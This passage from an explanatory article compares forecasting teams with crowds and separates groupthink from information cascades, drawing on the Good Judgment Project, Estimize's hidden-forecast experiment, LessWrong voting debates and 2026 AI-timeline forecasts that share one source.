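| Tetlock and colleagues | Teams or markets with people working alone | Roughly 10% better |
| Mellers and colleagues | Untrained teams with untrained people alone, year 1 | 5% better in the first week, 29% in the last (calculated from their scores) |
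| Schoemaker and Tetlock | Each group with random guessing | Untrained 36% better, trained 41%, teams 44%, elite teams 66% |

Ordinary teams show the smallest advantage in the last row. If these percentages are reductions in error, trained people had 59% of the error of random guessing and teams of trained people had 56%, so the teams had only about 5% less error. The timing of a forecast also matters, since the 23% lies between the experiment's first-week and last-week figures. Every comparison favors teams, but these results don't justify expecting a 23% improvement just from having colleagues forecast together.

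The book's ranking of markets above ordinary teams is less secure. Tetlock told the 2015 seminar that the two mostly performed at close to the same level, and the 2014 paper says that they helped about equally. Penn Almanac, in *Prediction Polls More Accurate Than Prediction Markets*, describes a later study in which polls, where people state probabilities directly, tended to do better than markets. Tetlock also noted that the organizers could not pay people for accuracy in the project's markets, and had not shown that superforecasters could reliably beat large financial markets.

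### Which safeguards did anyone test?

When someone at the seminar asked about groupthink, Tetlock said it was "not much of a threat" in such a tournament because the teams met online and had no leader. Other features of the teams may also have limited conformity.

Members did not have to reach a consensus. A doubter could enter a different number without blocking a decision or persuading anyone, and everyone would later see who had been right. Warren Hatch, who runs the forecasting company Good Judgment, told Aviva Investors that this frees people to express unusual views, because a few wild forecasts do not affect the median.

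Most members also used pseudonyms, so nobody on the forecasting site could tell a professor from a student. Hatch says anonymity helps because people in a group tend to adopt the view of whoever has the highest status. Kennedy got a similar effect by leaving the room while his advisers talked.

Team members still differed in status, though. They could see each other's accuracy scores, which gave them a reason to listen to whoever had been right before. Past accuracy is a better basis for authority than rank or charm, but it could also lead a whole team to copy its best forecaster. Horowitz and his colleagues acknowledge the risk that the others would then stop doing their share of the work.

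Every team had all of these features and none was tested separately, so the tournament doesn't show how much each contributed to the teams' success. The laboratory experiments on groupthink give some independent support for doing without a directive leader or a unanimous decision. The tournament makes it plausible that pseudonyms and visible scores helped, but doesn't establish it.

The same is true of the lessons in how to disagree. Tetlock says that the teams learned "precision questioning" and "constructive confrontation", a phrase he credits to Andy Grove, the former head of Intel. Precision questioning means politely questioning the details of a vague claim. If a teammate writes that a government is losing its grip, one might ask what would count as losing it, by when, and what the evidence is. All the teams received such guidance, so there were no untaught teams for comparison.

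The organizers tested their general training by giving it to some teams and not to others. According to Horowitz and his colleagues, it encouraged forecasters to seek out dissenting views and to practice "red teaming", or deliberately arguing against the group's position. Trained forecasters were more accurate overall, but the training also covered probability and common biases, so the red teaming may have had nothing to do with it. The busiest member dominated discussion about as much in trained teams as in untrained ones, which suggests that telling people to welcome dissent does little to spread discussion more evenly.

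One superforecaster told Kokotajlo that it had become common on their forums to appoint a red team to find arguments against whatever the consensus seemed to be. This is the same idea as Janis's devil's advocate. The evidence that it helped comes from one person's recollection.

These safeguards did not always work. Tetlock recalled a question about whether Swiss or French investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters treated this as a question about whether Israel had killed him. They were sure it had not, and regarded anyone who thought otherwise as anti-Semitic, which quickly ended the conversation. Investigators did find polonium. The best superforecasters had noticed that the polonium could have got there in several ways, so expecting a positive test did not require accusing Israel.

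This is the closest thing to groupthink in the accounts of the tournament. Members were convinced of their own morality, and dissenters faced social penalties even among strangers using pseudonyms. Tetlock said some teams had such taboos, which sometimes hurt performance, but he did not say how many teams had them.

### How Good Judgment now handles disagreement

Good Judgment grew out of the project and now advises organizations. Good Judgment's *The Problem with Agreement and Three Questions to Fix It* recommends that a team ask what its members agree on, what they disagree on, and what would change their minds. It warns that many discussions stop after the first question because agreement feels productive.

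For the second question, the company suggests "adversarial collaboration", a method that Kahneman championed. Together, the opposing sides choose specific questions they disagree on, make forecasts and track who turns out to be right. For example, two executives who disagree about a new product could each give a probability that it will sell 10,000 units by June, without having to settle the argument in the meeting.

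For the third, it suggests a pre-mortem, in which members imagine that their decision has failed and work out why. This makes criticism part of the task, so members can raise doubts without seeming disloyal. The company says that a Canadian investment firm did this in 2019 while assessing China's economy and listed a SARS-like outbreak among the risks, which left it better prepared for the coronavirus. But the company sells such workshops, and the firm also listed a trade conflict and a property slump. A fair test would also count the pre-mortems that missed what went wrong.

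Schoemaker and Tetlock similarly advise businesses to have a team explore a problem widely and then argue about it, but they also want the team to settle on a prediction. The tournament teams never had to do that, and a company that needs a single number could avoid it too by using the median of the members' forecasts.

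## How do information cascades and herding differ from groupthink, and what do forecasters do about them?

In groupthink, people agree because they want to, whereas in an information cascade they agree because each has sensibly concluded that the others probably know better. Herding means moving one's forecast towards other people's for any reason, so it covers both. All of these can look the same from outside, but a remedy for one may not work for another.

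Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who wrote a book on group decisions with the psychologist Reid Hastie, explained the difference in an interview with Guszcza (2015), *From groupthink to collective intelligence*. Some people stay quiet because of social pressure: they don't want their boss or colleagues to think them malcontents. Others stay quiet even without that pressure, because they assume that if everyone else likes the plan, their own doubts are probably mistaken.

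Two members of a team might each start with a private estimate of 30% for an event that most of their teammates put at 70%. One says 70% to avoid an argument. The other says 60% because she thinks her teammates may have read something she missed. On an anonymous ballot, the first would write 30%, but the second would still write 60%, so the team would have to ask specifically for her initial estimate.

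Both motives appeared in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in a 2007 blog post, two years before he founded LessWrong. Asch asked volunteers which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The volunteers gave that answer too about a third of the time. Some said afterwards that they thought the others must be right, and some said that they hadn't wanted to stand out.

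Sunstein also told Guszcza that Janis's exact hypothesis is hard to work out from his book. He prefers to study group polarization, the tendency of a group to end up with a more extreme version of its members' initial view. In his research with Hastie, Daniel Kahneman and others, jurors who were already angry at a company became harsher after talking to each other. Among forecasters, moving to a more extreme view isn't always a mistake, because the members may each have different evidence. Extremizing can improve a crowd forecast for the same reason.

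### How sensible people copy a mistake

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a standard model of cascades in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research since then. One of its real-world examples is the queue for kidney transplants, where patients turn down good kidneys because the patients ahead of them did.

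Suppose people bet in turn on whether two countries will sign a treaty. Yes and No start out equally likely. Each person has one private clue, which is right two times out of three, and can see the earlier bets but not the clues behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own clue.

Ann bets first, and she bets Yes because her clue points to Yes. Bob can infer her clue from her bet. If his own clue points to No, the two cancel and he bets No, so his bet reveals his clue too. Suppose he also bets Yes. Carol now knows of two clues for Yes. Even if hers points to No, the odds still favor Yes by 2 to 1, so she bets Yes. Dan learns nothing from her bet, because she would have bet Yes whatever her clue was. He is in the same position Carol was, and so is everyone after him.

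If Ann and Bob had disagreed, their clues would have cancelled and Carol would have started afresh. For each such pair, the chances are:

- both clues are right: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9
- both clues are wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9
- the clues disagree: 4/9

A cascade is therefore wrong one time in five. The first two people set one off 56% of the time, and one has begun by the tenth bet 98% of the time.

A hundred Yes bets in a row therefore justify only 80% confidence, the same as the first two did. A cascade of any length is about as reliable as the majority view among five people who wrote down their clues separately. The majority view among 11 such people would be wrong about 12% of the time, and among 101, less than 0.1%.

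Yet nobody in the line has made a mistake. Someone who arrives late is right 80% of the time if she copies the people ahead of her and 67% of the time if she follows her own clue. But when she copies them, the people behind her don't learn what her clue was.

Small changes to the rules matter a good deal. If people with balanced evidence toss a coin instead of following their own clue, the cascade is right only 71% of the time, because Bob's Yes might have been a coin toss. Letting the best-informed person go first also reduces accuracy. If everyone knows that Ann's clue is slightly more reliable than theirs, Bob copies her even when his clue disagrees, and the whole crowd ends up relying on her clue alone. That could happen in a forecasting team whose members can see each other's past scores. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in reverse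 order of seniority, and US Navy courts still do something similar.

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2020), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, proved that when people decide one after another, the crowd can avoid settling on the wrong answer if people occasionally ignore everyone else. Under the best policy, they do this less often as more people decide, so the hundredth person is a tenth as likely to ignore the others as the tenth person is.

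Cascades are also easy to break. If someone shows the whole line a clue for No, the next person whose own clue points to No will bet No. A group held together by pressure should be harder to move, since a dissenter still faces punishment after new evidence arrives. This suggests that an outside observer can roughly tell the two apart by how a group responds to one good piece of contrary evidence. People in a cascade should welcome it, whereas Janis's groups explained such evidence away.

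### Why probabilities help, and where they don't

Forecasters can usually state any probability rather than bet Yes or No, and in the standard model this prevents a cascade. Ann would say 67% and Bob 80%. Carol, whose clue points to No, would say 67%, and Dan could tell from the drop what her clue was. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that a cascade normally can't form when even a small difference in someone's evidence changes what she does.

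This depends on knowing which forecasts each person had seen. If Dan doesn't know whether Carol had looked at the earlier forecasts, he can't tell whether her 67% is an independent estimate or a compromise with them. Full cascades are probably rare in forecasting tournaments for this reason, but partial copying is easy.

It also causes trouble when someone averages the forecasts. In the treaty example, Carol's 67% already accounts for all three clues. Averaging it with Ann's 67% and Bob's 80% gives 71%, which is too high because Ann's clue is counted three times and Carol's only once. So even if everyone has updated perfectly, their average can be worse than the last forecast.

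### The argument on LessWrong

LessWrong uses "information cascade" more loosely than economists do. Its definition, in *Information Cascades*, covers any case in which people update on one another's beliefs and may end up with a self-reinforcing opinion that doesn't reflect reality. The site lists groupthink as a separate, related topic.

LessWrong members have not always distinguished information cascades from groupthink. Johnicholas (2009), in *Information cascades*, imagined a version of the site where 60% of posts are good and readers judge a post correctly 80% of the time. The first reader likes a post and votes it up. The second thinks it is bad, but his opinion and the first vote cancel out, leaving the original 60% chance that the post is good, so he votes it up too. Every later reader does the same. One bad post in five would get a mistaken upvote from its first reader and then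 never receive a downvote. Johnicholas called this "a nightmare scenario of groupthink", although the readers in the example are only trying to vote correctly and have no desire to agree.

Several commenters thought the readers were answering the wrong question. One of them, gmweinberg, wrote that a vote meant to inform later readers should report the voter's own opinion, and that voters should take other people's votes into account only if the vote is a bet and they gain by being right.

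Voting independently was an easy fix on LessWrong because nobody lost anything by it. Independence is much harder in forecasting, because a scored forecast is a bet, and a forecaster who ignores a well-informed crowd will usually get a worse score. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off if everyone does it. His comparison fits forecasting tournaments better than LessWrong votes.

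Another commenter, Erik, suggested asking everyone to vote twice, once before considering the other votes and once after. Readers would learn from the first count, and the site would use the second for everything else, such as choosing posts for its front page.

The commenters also showed how hard it is to spot a cascade from its results. Roko noticed that the scores of recent posts fell into two clumps, from 0 to 3 and from 14 to 23, and suspected something like a cascade. Nebu offered another explanation, that busy people sort posts by score and never open the low ones, so only the good posts collect votes. MichaelHoward proposed testing whether displayed scores change how people vote by showing some readers a score that was too high and others one that was too low.

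Three days after Johnicholas's post, another member, Marcello, published a tool that hides vote counts and commenters' names. Hiding names also stops people from deferring to whoever is famous on the site. Yudkowsky said he might link to Johnicholas's post when explaining how people should vote. He has also warned against a community becoming so proud of its dissent that members feel awkward about agreeing. A forecaster who always moves away from the crowd is influenced by it as much as one who always follows it.

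### Does seeing the crowd make the crowd worse?

Suppose a company is about to report earnings of 10 cents a share. One forecaster says 6 cents and another, working alone, would have said 14. Their average is exactly right. If the second sees the first forecast and comes down to 11, she has become more accurate, but the average has fallen to 8.5. A simple identity explains how both can happen:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts.

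In the example, the individuals' average squared error falls from 16 to 8.5, but the variance falls further, from 16 to 6.25. The crowd's squared error therefore rises from 0 to 2.25.

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, found the same pattern on Estimize, a website where analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. Da and Huang could tell whether users had looked at other people's forecasts before making their own. Users who had looked relied less on their own information and were more accurate, but the crowd forecast was less accurate when more users had looked.

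To check whether the people who look are just those who know least, the researchers ran an experiment in 2015. They hid the other Estimize forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen stocks, though everyone could still see the average Wall Street forecast. They paired each blind forecast with one made within a day by another user who could see the other forecasts. The blind forecasts were individually slightly worse, but their average was closer to the truth for 62 of 103 earnings reports. If both methods were equally good, chance would produce a margin at least this large only about 2% of the time.

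A pilot with 13 companies used a procedure similar to Erik's two votes. Users made a blind forecast, then saw everyone else's and could revise. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies, less accurate for two, and tied for one. But the blind averages' total error was no smaller, because most of the ten wins were tiny. The wins added up to 3.2 cents a share, and the two losses added up to the same amount, nearly all of it from one company, Gilead.

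The results persuaded Estimize to initially hide other users' forecasts from everyone, starting in November 2015. Its crowd forecast had beaten Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment, and did so 64% of the time in the following year. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller, from 62% to 67%, and could easily have been luck. Other things on the site may also have changed over that period.

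Laboratory results are more mixed. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that when people saw each other's estimates, the estimates became more alike and people became more confident, but the average became no more accurate. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that influence sometimes helps, depending on what people would have said alone.

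If five people guess the number of jellybeans in a jar and say 400, 500, 600, 700 and 10,000, their average is 2,440. Letting them see each other's guesses would probably bring the highest guess down and improve the average. Almaatouq and colleagues found that groups were more likely to improve in this way when the first guesses included a few very high ones. When the guesses were spread more evenly, groups did better if everyone had equal influence.

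This exception probably matters less for forecasts of events. A probability can't go above 100%, so nobody can be wrong by a factor of fifteen, as the jellybean guesser was. A site can also take the median, which for the jellybean guesses is 600 without any discussion. So Estimize is the better guide for a forecasting site. But its users forecast earnings, not wars or elections, and hiding forecasts there seems to have helped modestly.

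### Hiding the crowd, and asking people what they think

Metaculus, one of the largest forecasting sites, hides its crowd forecast from everyone for a while after a question opens, so that the first few predictions don't influence later ones too much. Users can also choose to hide it permanently. Metaculus was still delaying crowd forecasts in fall 2026, when it listed one question's estimate as due to appear in four days.

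Estimize makes late arrivals commit to a number before they see anyone else's, which protects the crowd from copying. On Metaculus, people who arrive after the first few days see the crowd forecast straight away unless they have turned it off, so they can copy it. But they can also start from what the crowd already knows, which should improve their own forecasts. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which makes sense if later forecasters have built on earlier ones.

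Concern about cascades in AI forecasting led to a series of questions on LessWrong in March 2019, with up to $800 in prizes for good answers. One organizer was building a Metaculus section for AI forecasts. He hoped that putting forecasts and their reasons in one place would help the field avoid cascades, but he worried that newcomers would give the crowd's opinion too much weight. The series prompted some useful suggestions and reading lists, but nobody tested whether such a site would reduce copying.

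One reply gave an example of how to report an opinion while showing where it came from. A forecaster might say that her own model gives 25%, that the consensus is 90%, and that she trusts each equally, so her final forecast is 57.5%. The 25% is her independent impression, the probability she would give before considering other people's opinions. She should act on the 57.5%, but anyone else who wants to combine opinions needs the 25%.

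Suppose an expert publishes a forecast of 80%. Two other people privately think 40% and 50%, but they each average their own estimate with the expert's and report 60% and 65%. The three published forecasts average 68%, compared with 57% for the three independent impressions. The expert's opinion gets two thirds of the weight in the published average because it also makes up half of each of the other two forecasts.

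The method's weakness is that people who have seen the crowd's forecast may not know what they would have thought without it. After seeing a crowd forecast of 90%, a person finds it hard to give an honest 25%. Writing down a forecast before seeing the others solves this, and is easy to do in a meeting or a shared document. But people who have read the same article may still share its mistakes.

Johnicholas's last recommendation was "Broadcast novel evidence, not conclusions." This follows from the cascade model, because the crowd would have kept learning if Carol had shown Dan her clue as well as her bet. Sharing evidence also helps readers spot shared sources. If two forecasters link to the same article, readers can see that they have one piece of evidence between them.

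People don't do this reliably when left to themselves. As Sunstein told Guszcza, groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and a fact that only one member knows often never comes up. He recommends giving members different jobs, so that each has something of their own to report. A forecasting team could ask one person to look up how often similar events have happened and another to follow the local news. Sharing these findings can make members' errors more alike, so it would be sensible to record everyone's own forecast first.

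### Forecasts about AI, and by AI

According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), several well-known forecasters all expected in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

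Their forecasts are not independent evidence, because they say that "the single biggest source" of their change was a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of AI, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, all their forecasts are probably too early.

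The same report also influenced people outside the group. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relies on it. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report, and she thanks Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments on her article. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people rethinking their forecasts in response to the report. Agreement among all these articles is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent authors would be.

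None of this is evidence of groupthink. The co-authors named the new evidence that changed their minds and estimated how far it should move them. They also checked that evidence against other methods, including one based on self-reported productivity gains, which pointed to mid-2028. They have disagreed in public before. A reader of an earlier update on the AI Futures Project's blog found it odd that Lifland and Kokotajlo published such different forecasts, and asked whether they were failing to persuade each other.

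It isn't a cascade in the economists' sense either, since the forecasters had read the report themselves and weren't just copying one another. Sharing a good source is reasonable, but a reader would be wrong to treat six forecasts that rely on one estimate as six independent estimates.

AI forecasters can have the same problem without seeing each other's forecasts. Two programs built on the same language model have learned from the same text and may well make the same mistakes. Taking the median of fifty copies of one model would reduce the effect of random differences between their answers, but any mistake they all share would remain. Metaculus leaves bots out of its crowd forecasts by default.
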